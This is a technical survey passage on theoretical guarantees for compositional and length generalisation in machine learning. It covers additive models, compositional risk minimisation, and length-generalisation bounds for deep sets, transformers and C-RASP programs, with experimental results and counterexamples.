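*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) shows experimentally that a single training fact can greatly affect a network's accuracy on unseen combinations. The initial training facts left a rule ambiguous, and one extra fact resolved it. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks of depth 1, 2 and 3 got 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the held-out combinations right with the extra fact, and 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6% without it.

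### Correlated continuous features

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a guarantee for additive models f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), where each fᵢ can be any function of one feature or a group of features. The joint distribution of the features may change a lot between training and test, under two conditions:

- The distribution of each feature, or group of features, does not shift significantly.
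- The covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned, meaning that no weighted combination of features has a variance close to zero compared with the others.

The covariance condition matters because strong correlation between features in training can make the training error much smaller than the test error. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ in training but are independent in the test environment. If the learned function is wrong by ε(x₁ − x₂), its mean squared error is 2ε²(1 − ρ) in training and 2ε² in testing. With ρ = 0.99, the test error is 100 times the training error, and with ρ = 1, the training error is zero for every ε.

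If the features are Gaussian and ρ is positive, no other additive error grows by a factor larger than 1/(1 − ρ). Here 1 − ρ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. In *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models* (2019), the same eigenvalue controls how well additive models can be fitted.

For other distributions, the ordinary covariance matrix can fail to show that f is undetermined at an unseen combination. Suppose training includes the four combinations of x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = ±1, plus (0, 0), all equally often. The features are uncorrelated, but the graph is disconnected, so f(0, 1) is undetermined. According to Mahajan and colleagues, Dong and Ma's condition for discrete features is that the graph is connected.

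Without additivity or some other restriction, even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the training support. *Engression* (2023) describes Dong and Ma as showing that two such networks can match perfectly on one distribution and behave very differently on another. In the 2 × 2 table, adding a single unit, c·max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), to the network's output leaves the three observed values unchanged and changes the fourth by c, which can be any number. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized", but to their knowledge this was the first such result to go beyond both linear models and bounded ratios between test and training densities.

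### A known composition function

Many features do not simply add up. If one object in a picture stands in front of another, it hides part of it. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, therefore allow functions of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φₙ(zₙ)).

Their example is a picture of two sprites, which are simple coloured shapes. The vector z_k lists the position, shape, size and colour of sprite k, φ_k draws that sprite on its own canvas, and C lays one canvas over the other. The learner must already know C, and it has to learn the functions φ_k from z and the finished picture.

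The 2 × 2 table shows why. With training values of 3, 5 and 4, the fourth value is 6 if C adds its inputs, 5 × 4/3 ≈ 6.67 if C multiplies them, and 5 if C takes the larger input. All three rules fit the training data perfectly.

Theorem 1 guarantees that a model with the correct C that fits the training distribution exactly is also correct on new combinations. It makes these assumptions:

- **Smoothness:** C and the component functions are differentiable, and C satisfies a limit on how fast it changes.
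- **Compositional support:** every value of each component that occurs at test time also occurs in training.
- **Sufficient support:** for each value of a component, the training examples that share it reveal that component's whole output. If the front sprite always hides the same corner of the one behind, nobody can learn what that corner looks like.
- **A starting point:** the learned and true component functions agree at one training point.

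The proof uses derivatives. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂z_k = (∂C/∂φ_k)·(∂φ_k/∂z_k).

The training distribution determines the left side, and the learner knows C. If the examples that share a value of z_k together show how every part of φ_k's output affects the picture, only one value of ∂φ_k/∂z_k is possible. Integrating from the starting point then gives φ_k at every training value of z_k, and C gives the output for every combination. Ordinary training to match the pictures is enough, so the learner does not have to calculate these derivatives.

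Besides these assumptions, the theorem needs the training support to be connected, which is the continuous version of a connected graph. Suppose C is addition and each component takes values between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, but training shows only pairs in which both values are low or both are high. A model that adds 1 to φ₁ when its input is high and subtracts 1 from φ₂ when its input is high has the correct derivatives everywhere, matches all the training outputs, and agrees with the true functions at any low starting point. It is still wrong by 1 on every pair with one low and one high value.

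Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theory with 100,000 training pictures per experiment. They compared a network built around C with an ordinary network of similar size. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average picture:

| Training pictures | Network | R² on training distribution | R² on all combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All combinations | Ordinary | 0.931 | 0.931 |
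| All combinations | Built around C | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One sprite varies at a time | Ordinary | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite varies at a time | Built around C | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| The two sprites are always similar | Built around C | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| One varies at a time, with some positions missing | Built around C | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The ordinary network could represent all the combinations when trained on them, so its failure in the third row comes from the missing combinations and not from a lack of capacity. When some positions were missing from training, the network built around C had its errors concentrated at exactly those positions. When the two sprites were so similar that part of the one behind was always hidden, R² fell to 0.589 and varied widely between runs.

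The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one version, each component also had a transparency value, so no training set could satisfy sufficient support, because changing the colour of a fully transparent pixel does not change the picture. The network still reached an R² of 0.979 on all combinations.

The conditions can be hard to verify in practice. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) uses a related additive form to generate data, but offers no guarantee because its process could not be shown to meet the sufficient-support condition. Wiedemer and colleagues consider a known C realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language. Their theorem also requires an exact fit in training and does not bound the error when the fit is approximate.

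### Learning the components from images alone

The sprite experiments give the learner the true position, shape, size and colour of each sprite. A learner given ordinary photographs has to discover such variables itself. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), by Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, studies this problem for autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses each image into hidden variables and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. An additive decoder makes a separate image from each group of hidden variables and adds these images together.

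An autoencoder can reconstruct every training image perfectly and still fail when its stored features are recombined. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the positions of two objects, and the autoencoder stores their sum and difference instead. An unrestricted decoder can recover both positions from these, so it reconstructs every training image. But combining the sum from an image with positions (1, 0) and the difference from one with positions (0, 0) gives a sum of 1 and a difference of 0. The decoder then draws both objects at ½, a position that appears in neither image.

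Identification means that each learned group of variables corresponds to one true group, up to the order of the groups and an invertible change within each, so no learned group mixes two true ones. Combining one object's variables from one image with the other object's variables from a second image then gives a picture of those two objects together. An additive decoder helps because it generally cannot produce an object whose position depends on a mixture of two groups. The exceptions include images that depend linearly on the positions, because each object's contribution then splits into a part that depends on the sum of the positions and a part that depends on their difference. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that additive decoders can identify the variables and produce images of unseen combinations, and in their experiments both results depended on additivity.

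*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady and co-authors, 2023) proves related results for object-centric models, which keep a separate group of variables for each object and whose decoders usually resemble additive ones. Even when the decoder can generate an image of a new combination, the encoder may fail to recover the variables from it, because it has never received such an image. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and co-authors, 2023) addresses this by also training the encoder to recover the variables from images of new combinations generated by the decoder.

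Simply adding images cannot represent one object hiding another. Lachapelle and colleagues leave for future work decoders that use masks to select which object is visible at each pixel.

### Compositional risk minimisation

An additive decoder gives one image for each combination of features, but many different photographs show a waterbird on land. Mahajan and colleagues allow for this by making log-probabilities additive instead. In their model, an image x with attributes z₁, …, zₘ has density

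p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)) / N(z).

Each *energy* Eᵢ measures how poorly the image fits one attribute, and N(z) makes the density integrate to 1.

If training includes every Waterbirds group except waterbirds on land, the rule from the 2 × 2 table gives the missing density, up to a constant factor:

p(x | waterbird, land) ∝ p(x | waterbird, water) · p(x | landbird, land) / p(x | landbird, water).

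For example, suppose all three groups have Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every direction. If the two in the numerator have means (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and the one in the denominator has mean (1, 1), the formula gives a Gaussian with mean (−1, −1). The formula never produces negative probabilities, which can occur in the extrapolation game by Rosenfeld and colleagues. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) studies when a similar formula works for models that generate text.

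Estimating the density of an image is difficult, so compositional risk minimisation (CRM) trains a classifier:

1. Train a network to predict all the attributes of an image together. The score for a combination z is minus the sum of its energies, plus the logarithm of its frequency in training, minus an offset B(z) learned for each observed combination.
2. Calculate the offset for every combination, including unobserved ones. It should equal log N(z), which can be estimated by averaging a function of the learned scores over the training images.
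3. Replace the training frequencies with the test frequencies, or with equal ones if the test frequencies are unknown. To predict the bird, add up the probabilities over backgrounds.

If step 1 recovers the exact probabilities and the test frequencies are correct, the resulting classifier is the best possible for any set of combinations in the discrete affine hull (Theorem 2).

The hull grows quickly. Five attributes with ten values each have 100,000 combinations. At least 46 are needed for the hull to contain them all, and the proof of Theorem 3 shows that about 160 random draws are enough on average. For a 95% guarantee, the proof uses a crude inequality that multiplies this number by 20.

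Mahajan and colleagues also prove that training data do not determine the densities outside the hull. In the proof, they give an unseen group a uniform density over all of space. This is not a valid probability density, but a bounded change to the energies would also work.

The tests of CRM removed one group at a time from the training and validation data but kept it in the test data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the choice of removed group. Logit correction adjusts a classifier's scores for how common each group was in training. In NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes and six contexts, 23 of the 360 combinations were already missing from the training data.

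| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 28.7 | 42.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 60.5 | 55.8 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 8.1 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.9 | 53.5 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 40.3 |

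Group DRO reaches 87.3% on Waterbirds when all four groups are present, but 45 points less when one is missing. CRM drops from 86.0% to 78.7%. CRM's lead over the next best method is clearest on CelebA, where it grew from 14 to 28.9 points with three more attributes. On Waterbirds and NICO++, its lead is within random variation between runs. A variant of logit correction reached 77.3% on Waterbirds.

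The calculated offsets account for much of CRM's performance. With the offsets from step 1 instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 55.7% on Waterbirds and 58.9% on CelebA. CRM also scored below its average in some hard cases. When Mahajan and colleagues removed the hardest group from MultiNLI, CRM reached only 31.0%, though the variant of logit correction did worse, at 19.7%. All the networks had been pretrained on other data, so the removed combinations may not have been entirely new to them.

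### Interactions and unknown rules

Three observed cells in a 2 × 2 table cannot show whether additivity holds, because an additive function can fit any three values. The same applies when the values are energies. If waterbirds hold their wings differently on land, data from the other three groups will not show it. Larger tables allow a partial check. An additive function on a 3 × 3 table has only five free parameters, so eight observed values provide three independent tests of additivity.

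Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, replace additivity with a more flexible form. Each feature value has a vector, and the expected label is the inner product of the two vectors. If the vectors have r entries, the table of labels is a matrix of rank at most r. Divide it into four blocks, with M₂₂ unobserved. If M₁₁ is invertible and has the same rank as the whole matrix, then

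M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂.

This form includes additive tables, which have rank at most 2. Suppose the rows of a 3 × 3 table are (3, 5, 8), (4, 6, 9) and (7, 9, ?). With the top-left 2 × 2 block as M₁₁, the formula gives 12, the same answer as addition, although it assumes only that the table has rank 2. This weaker assumption requires more observed cells, and M₁₁ must have the same rank as the whole table. For example, if the vectors are single numbers and a 2 × 2 table has the rows (0, 0) and (4, ?), the missing value can be anything.

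Earlier results for this pattern of missing data required the table to have an exact low rank or the importance of successive vector entries to drop sharply. Real tables rarely have an exact low rank, so Simchowitz and colleagues allow the importance to decline gradually. The error of their two-stage training method on the missing block approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) keeps an additive part and adds non-linear functions of weighted sums of the features. Noise is added to each sum before the non-linear function g is applied, so the training labels can include values of g beyond the observed sums. For example, suppose the label is g(x₁ + x₂ + noise), with noise between −1 and 1, and training includes every combination of 0 and 1 except (1, 1). The largest observed sum is 1, but noise can raise the argument of g to 2, the value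 of the missing sum. The method assumes that the interaction part is monotonic, so the order of the arguments can be inferred from the order of the labels.

Another way to allow interactions is to limit which features interact. In *Learning by Analogy* (2025), concepts such as an object and its surroundings influence hidden variables, which in turn produce the image. The model can generalise to a new combination if, for each hidden variable, some training example gives its direct causes the same values as they have in the new combination. This can be a different example for each hidden variable. Suppose concepts A and B jointly determine one hidden variable, and B and C jointly determine another. Training examples with (A₁, B₁, C₂) and (A₂, B₁, C₁) then cover the new combination (A₁, B₁, C₁), however A and B interact. If A and C also jointly determined a hidden variable, the model would need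 a training example with both A₁ and C₁.

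## Why the theory does not carry over to sequences, and what is proved instead

The guarantees so far apply to inputs with a fixed number of entries. Sentences, sums and sensor recordings have no fixed length, and a model is often given sequences longer than any in its training data. Predicting correctly on these longer sequences is called length generalisation. If each element of a sequence, or token, is a vector of n numbers, a sequence of length t contains nt numbers, so sequences of different lengths belong to different spaces.

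### Where the fixed-size theorems break

The training distribution gives probability zero to every sequence longer than the longest training example, so support overlap fails for all of them, whatever tokens they contain. The ratio of test density to training density is infinite for these sequences, and reweighting the training data cannot produce a longer example.

Padding every sequence with blanks up to some large length does not solve the problem, even though it fixes the dimension. Position T + 1 is blank in every training example, so any other token there is a new feature value, which the guarantees for unseen combinations do not cover.

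The number of environments required also grows with sequence length. The 2019 theorem for linear IRM requires more than 2d − 1 environments when the input has d numbers and the representation has rank 1. With 20 numbers per token, that is more than 399 environments at length 10 and more than 3,999 at length 100, so no finite number is enough for every length. Treating each training length as an environment does not help, because a rule can stay the same up to length T and change afterwards.

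The theorem by Wiedemer and colleagues assumes a known function C that combines n components. A model trained with ten components learns φ₁ to φ₁₀, but nothing about φ₁₁ or how C would combine it with the others.

The simplest counterexample is a model that returns the correct sum of up to T numbers, but adds one to the sum when there are more than T. If the training sequences have at most T numbers, this model has zero training error even with infinite data, and so does a model that always returns the correct sum. Ahuja and Mansouri give the general version, where a function equals the true one, f, up to length T and f + c beyond it. To exclude such functions, a guarantee has to restrict the models the learner may choose from.

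Some of the earlier theory carries over to sequences. The Cartesian-product definition of compositional generalisation still applies at a fixed length. Identification arguments also work if the model applies the same function at every position, because what it learns about a token at one position then applies at all the others. A learner can also control the largest loss over training lengths, much as group DRO does over groups.

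### Guarantees from short sequences

Ahuja and Mansouri define length and compositional generalisation for a model trained on sequences of length up to T. The model achieves length generalisation if its error is zero at every length. It achieves compositional generalisation if its error is zero on all sequences of length up to T that combine token values seen at each position in training.

Their example is multiplication. The model learns from pairs of numbers with |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| ≤ ½, which form a diamond inside the unit square. Each number takes every value from 0 to 1, but pairs near the corners, such as (0.9, 0.9), never occur. Compositional generalisation means multiplying those pairs correctly, and length generalisation means multiplying three or more numbers.

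The simplest architecture they study is the deep set, which has the form

h(x₁, …, x_t) = ω(ψ(x₁) + … + ψ(x_t)).

The same function ψ processes every token, and ω turns the sum into a prediction. Multiplication of positive numbers has this form, with the logarithm as ψ and the exponential as ω. Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- **Realisability:** the true function is itself a deep set of the allowed kind.
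- **Limited capacity:** ω is a single layer, σ(A·), with a known, smooth, one-to-one activation σ such as the sigmoid. The function ψ is differentiable.
- **Diversity:** every token value in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ occurs in training. The combinations may fill only part of the space, but that part must have positive volume around or arbitrarily near each of its points.

Let the true function be σ(B Σ φ(xⱼ)). A model with zero training error agrees with it on the training sequences, and σ is one-to-one, so

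A Σ ψ(xⱼ) = B Σ φ(xⱼ).

Now change one token and hold the others fixed. Both sides must change by the same amount, so Aψ(x) and Bφ(x) have the same derivatives and can differ only by a constant c. Over T tokens the constants add up to Tc. Since the two sums are equal, c = 0 and Aψ(x) = Bφ(x) for every token value. The two sums therefore agree for any combination of tokens and any number of them. (If training includes labels for single tokens, the equation gives this result directly.)

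The known activation matters because Theorem 2 allows ω to be any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse, and a version of the counterexample still applies to such functions. Suppose each token is a number between 0 and 1 and the task is to add them, so training sums lie between 0 and T. Let ω(s) = s up to T and s + (s − T)² beyond it. This function is smooth and invertible and fits all the training data, but it is wrong whenever a longer sequence has a sum above T.

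Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming that the features φ(x₁) and φ(x₂) of two tokens together take every possible value. As stated, the assumptions conflict, because a continuous φ is bounded on a closed cube. Keeping tokens strictly inside the cube can fix this, for example with φ(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). The sum of features then takes every value in training. This is in effect the support overlap assumption again, but applied to the sum instead of the sequence.

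Ahuja and Mansouri prove similar theorems for three other architectures:

| Architecture | Main limits on the model | What training must contain | Smallest T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep set | Single output layer with a known activation | Every token value | 1 |
| Transformer | One attention layer without softmax, and the same kind of output layer | Every pair of token values, at any two positions | 2 |
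| State space model | Input, hidden state and output of equal size; invertible weights | Every real vector as first token, and enough linearly independent sequences | 2 |
| Recurrent network | As above, with sigmoid activations | Any region of sequences with positive volume | 2 |

Transformers are the architecture behind most language models. In the simplified version, the model at position i averages ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the current token and all earlier ones, then applies ω. Labels for single tokens determine Aψ(x, x), and labels for pairs then determine Aψ(x, x′) by subtraction. Every longer average uses only these terms. The theorem does not cover the softmax weighting that real transformers usually use. If ψ also depends on the distance between tokens, the result still holds as long as tokens more than a fixed distance apart do not interact.

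A state space model updates a hidden state by h_t = Λh_{t−1} + Bx_t and predicts ρ(h_t). Sequences of length one determine B and ρ up to an invertible matrix, and longer training sequences then determine Λ up to the same matrix. Every later step repeats the same update, so there is nothing more to learn. A recurrent network applies a sigmoid in each update, and its learned hidden state matches the true one except possibly in the order of its entries.

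### What the experiments found

In each experiment, Ahuja and Mansouri generated labels with a randomly chosen model and trained a second model of the same architecture to imitate it. Each token consisted of 20 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training sequences had at most ten tokens. On sequences of up to 100 tokens, the squared error stayed between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, and a linear function of the learned features explained 97–99% of the variation in the true features. Most of the networks had two hidden layers, although the theorems allow only one. A transformer with softmax attention also succeeded.

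For deep sets, low error at long lengths is a weaker test than it looks. The sum of features grows with length and then passes through sigmoid layers, so many outputs probably stay close to fixed values even if the sum is slightly wrong. The match between learned and true features does not have this weakness.

To test the models on new combinations, the researchers trained them only on sequences in which the sum for each of the 20 numbers in a token was within 0.5 of its midpoint. Test sequences came from the corners of the cube that this rule excludes. Squared errors ranged from 0.08 millionths for deep sets to 5.9 millionths for state space models.

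When each token entry could take only five values, errors were again small but grew with length. As length increased from 10 to 90, the transformer's error rose from 1.7 to 48.8 millionths and the recurrent network's from 0.22 to 1.3 millionths. The definition of length generalisation requires zero error, which a trained network only approximates.

Models failed beyond the training length when the true function was outside their class, for example when a recurrent network was trained to imitate a transformer. They also failed when the true function had a jump. In one test with deep sets, the true function added 0.2 to the labels of sequences longer than five. Networks trained only on the shorter sequences had an error of 0.0007 on those and 0.007 on longer ones, because they had learned the function without the jump and applied it at every length. Gradient descent therefore favoured the simpler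 function, though it was wrong in this test, whereas the counterexample might suggest that the networks would learn a jump that wasn't there.

### Larger classes of models

Ahuja and Mansouri also prove results with fewer restrictions on the architecture. If the class of models is finite and contains the true function, some training length T₀ is enough to guarantee generalisation to all longer sequences (Theorem 7). Every wrong model makes its first error at some length, and T₀ is the largest of these lengths. The theorem covers any architecture with a fixed number of weights, each stored with a fixed number of digits, because these allow only finitely many models. But it gives no way to calculate T₀, which can be very large. Suppose the task is to sum a sequence, and for every k up to a million the class contains a model that is correct up to length k and gives a total one too high on longer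 sequences. The learner then needs training sequences of more than a million numbers.

Theorem 8 covers infinite classes in which a small change to the weights can change the output only by a limited amount, and that limit is the same at every length. A finite grid of weights then approximates the whole class. The learner searches this grid for models with an error of at most ε at every training length, rather than on average. Beyond some T₀, every model it finds has an error of at most ε at all lengths.

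Plain addition does not meet this condition, because a small change in w can change the weighted sum w·(x₁ + … + x_t) by an amount proportional to t. Averages can meet it, and so can state space models whose memory of earlier tokens fades. The search is also impractical, because a grid with ten values per weight has 10¹⁰⁰ points for only 100 weights.

These theorems all assume infinite data and that the true function lies in the class or, in Theorem 8, within reach of its grid. They also require every model that fits the training data to generalise, although gradient descent may reach only some of those models. Accounting for which models it tends to reach might reduce the training length needed.

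### The RASP-L conjecture and limit transformers

In 2023, Hattie Zhou and co-authors proposed the RASP-L conjecture about when transformers generalise to longer inputs. RASP is a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, and RASP-L is a restricted version. The conjecture has three requirements:

- A transformer can perform the task at all lengths.
- A short RASP-L program can perform it.
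- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

Ahuja and Mansouri consider the last requirement strong, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. They replace it with conditions on the token values that occur and the length of the training sequences.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) formalises the conjecture for transformers with softmax attention and several layers. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position, which raises the problem of the eleventh component again. Huang and colleagues therefore study an infinite sequence of transformers, in which the nth has n positions. The nth transformer must reproduce the true function on inputs of up to n/2 tokens, wherever they are placed among those positions. Training then uses every position,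 but positions far apart never occur in the same input.

Among the transformers that fit, the learner picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on the number of layers, the size of the weights and other measures of complexity. One part of the penalty discourages attention based only on position, which could otherwise link distant positions by accident.

The main theorem uses a limit transformer, a mathematical object that accepts inputs of any length. Huang and colleagues require its position vectors to repeat with some fixed period, and its other positional effects to depend only on the distance between tokens and vanish beyond a fixed distance. They prove that such an object can compute a function at every length if and only if the learning procedure keeps its penalty bounded and eventually generalises from length n/2 to length n. The bounded penalty leaves only finitely many underlying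 algorithms, and longer inputs eventually rule out each wrong one, much as in the theorem for finite classes.

Researchers often check whether a task qualifies by writing it in C-RASP, a language based on counting. A C-RASP program can test whether a string has more a's than b's. It can also recognise balanced parentheses nested at most four deep, by checking that the number of unclosed parentheses stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism and uses an extension, C*-RASP, that has a similar guarantee. Both guarantees concern an idealised learner and hold only in the limit, so neither gives a bound on how long the training inputs must be.

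### How long the training sequences must be

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask whether the training length needed for generalisation can be calculated from the complexity of the true function. Their learner is given every string up to that length with its correct label and returns the simplest function that fits. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study limit transformers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, answer the question for all of C-RASP.

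| Source | Class of functions | Training length that is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Finite automata with c states | 2c − 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | One-layer C-RASP with constants up to q | Order q² |
| Chen and colleagues | Restricted two-layer C-RASP with K heads | q to a power proportional to K |
| Izzo and colleagues | One-layer limit transformers | Depends on weights, vocabulary and precision |
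| Yang and colleagues | Full two-layer C-RASP | No computable bound |
| Yang and colleagues | Transformers with fixed precision throughout | Exponential in the size of the model |

The bound for automata depends on measuring simplicity by the number of states. A two-state automaton can compute whether a string has an even number of ones, so strings of length two are enough for a learner biased towards small automata to learn this task. Transformers struggle with it because a function that needs few states need not be simple for a transformer.

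Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. Given a bound, an algorithm can decide this by comparing the two functions on every string up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that can decide equality can be used to list all descriptions up to a given complexity and find a shortest string that separates each unequal pair. The length of the longest such string gives the bound. Since no algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars generate the same language, no computable bound exists for them.

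Yang and colleagues use the same equivalence. They show how to write a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string encodes a whole-number solution to a given polynomial equation. To encode x·y = z, for example, the program counts symbols and accepts only strings that contain n copies of one symbol, m of another and nm of a third. No algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution, so none can decide, for every such program, whether it accepts any string. A program that accepts only very long strings behaves the same on short strings as a program that accepts nothing. This repeats the addition counterexample in a class that transformers can express.

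The result is consistent with the theorem by Huang and colleagues, because a sufficient training length exists for each function even though no algorithm can compute a bound on it from the size of the program. It is also consistent with the earlier two-layer bounds. The class studied by Chen and colleagues lacks constant offsets and cannot express nested parentheses of bounded depth, and Izzo and colleagues require some of the model's functions to change at a limited rate.

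If all numbers are rounded to a fixed precision, including those inside attention, a bound can be computed, but it is still very large. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2ᵖ a's. For p = 16, a learner needs a string of at least 65,536 tokens to tell this rule from one that rejects everything.

Izzo and colleagues' proof shows when shorter sequences can be enough. Suppose a model uses only the proportions of a's and b's. It then treats a string of 600,000 a's and 400,000 b's like one of three a's and two b's. For any two one-layer limit transformers and any long input, Izzo and colleagues construct a shorter input on which both models give nearly the same outputs as before. If the models agree to within ε on all short inputs, they therefore nearly agree on all long ones. The short inputs need a length of order

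max{2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε²}.

Here p is the precision in bits, γ is the smallest gap between attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, and s is the vocabulary size. The position vectors repeat with period Δ, and other positional effects reach τ tokens back. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second term by 64. These are upper bounds, so the true requirement may be much smaller.

Other work restricts the task. Izzo and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Golowich and co-authors of length generalisation for an abstract version of attention when the label depends on only a few of the input tokens. Izzo and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof that gradient descent finds a one-layer transformer that generalises on the task of selecting a few tokens.

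### Longer strings or more strings

Most of these theorems assume that the learner sees every short string. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) bound the error when the learner sees only N random short strings. They assume that the learned and true functions are both fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings.

Such a transformer can add information to its memory but never remove it. It therefore behaves like an automaton with a limited number of states that never returns to a state it has left. Henry and colleagues build such an automaton to track whether the two transformers have disagreed yet. If the automaton's longest path has at most C steps, then transformers that disagree on any string must also disagree on some string of length C.

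Suppose the training strings are random, with lengths up to K and s equally likely symbols. With high probability, the error at any length of K or more is at most

constant × (model complexity) / (N·a(K)).

Here a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each succeeding with probability 1/s. It is a lower bound on the probability that a string takes the automaton to a final state. If K < C, then a(K) = 0 and there is no guarantee for any N.

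With s = 2 and C = 10, a(K) is about 0.001 at K = 10 and 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore improves the bound as much as using about 600 times as many strings. Doubling it again, to 40, improves the bound by a factor of only 1.7, so extra strings are then more useful. In experiments on a formal language with a fixed number of training tokens, longer strings also worked better than additional short ones.

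The theorem's values of C are far too large for practical language models. Henry and colleagues take the smaller of two formulas. The first contains the number of representable values raised to the power of the attention head size plus one, which is above 10³⁰⁰ for 16-bit numbers and heads of size 64. The second exceeds 10⁴⁷ for 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000. The main theorem also assumes uniformly random strings, though Henry and colleagues extend it to some other distributions.

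### Other shifts in language models

Sequences can differ from the training data in ways other than length. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial languages that obey two rules, then gave them prompts that broke one. In one language, every string starts with b and has an even number of a's. A prompt that starts with a breaks the first rule, but a model can still complete it so that the second holds. An LSTM, a recurrent network, did so 86% of the time and a transformer 45%, where chance is 50%. Of the models tested, transformers did best on more complex languages, such as one whose strings are a run of a's followed by equally many b's.

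The training distribution does not determine the right completion for prompts to which it gives probability zero. Mészáros and colleagues propose that a rational model should complete such prompts using the simplest rules that fit its training data. No algorithm can carry out their ideal method exactly, and they prove no guarantee for trained networks.

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies the idea of invariance across environments to language models. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's worked answers. Here the larger model, GPT-4.5, rewrote each problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping its logical structure. The four subjects serve as environments.

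At each training step, the method calculates a gradient for each subject. It then multiplies each weight's average gradient by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of that weight's gradient across subjects and τ = 0.5. Weights whose gradients vary more across subjects therefore change less. The effect depends on the scale of the gradients. If they are around 0.001, V is around a millionth and the multiplier is almost exactly 1.

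The table gives accuracy in per cent on test problems from outside the training distribution:

| Method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
| Four-subject data, plain average | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Full method | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

About 70% of the improvement over ERM remains when the model trains on the rewritten problems with ordinary averaged gradients, so most of the benefit seems to come from the data. Training this way also beats IRM and V-REx by at least five points, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer their penalties.

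Cheng and colleagues also state a bound on the test loss. Apart from terms for sampling error, it is the training loss plus d + λG, where d is the divergence between training and test distributions and G is the total variance of the gradients across subjects. The bound does not guarantee performance in new environments, because the learner cannot calculate d without test data and the bound omits the best joint error that the original domain-adaptation bound includes. The proof also assumes that the loss splits into separate parts for logical features and shortcuts, which Cheng and colleagues concede is unlikely in a large language model.

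The bound also does not show an advantage over ERM. The proof adds the term λG to an existing bound without deriving that term. Because λ is zero when τ = 0 (ordinary training), the formula, applied consistently, gives ERM no penalty for gradient variance. Nothing in the theorem is specific to sequences longer than those in training.
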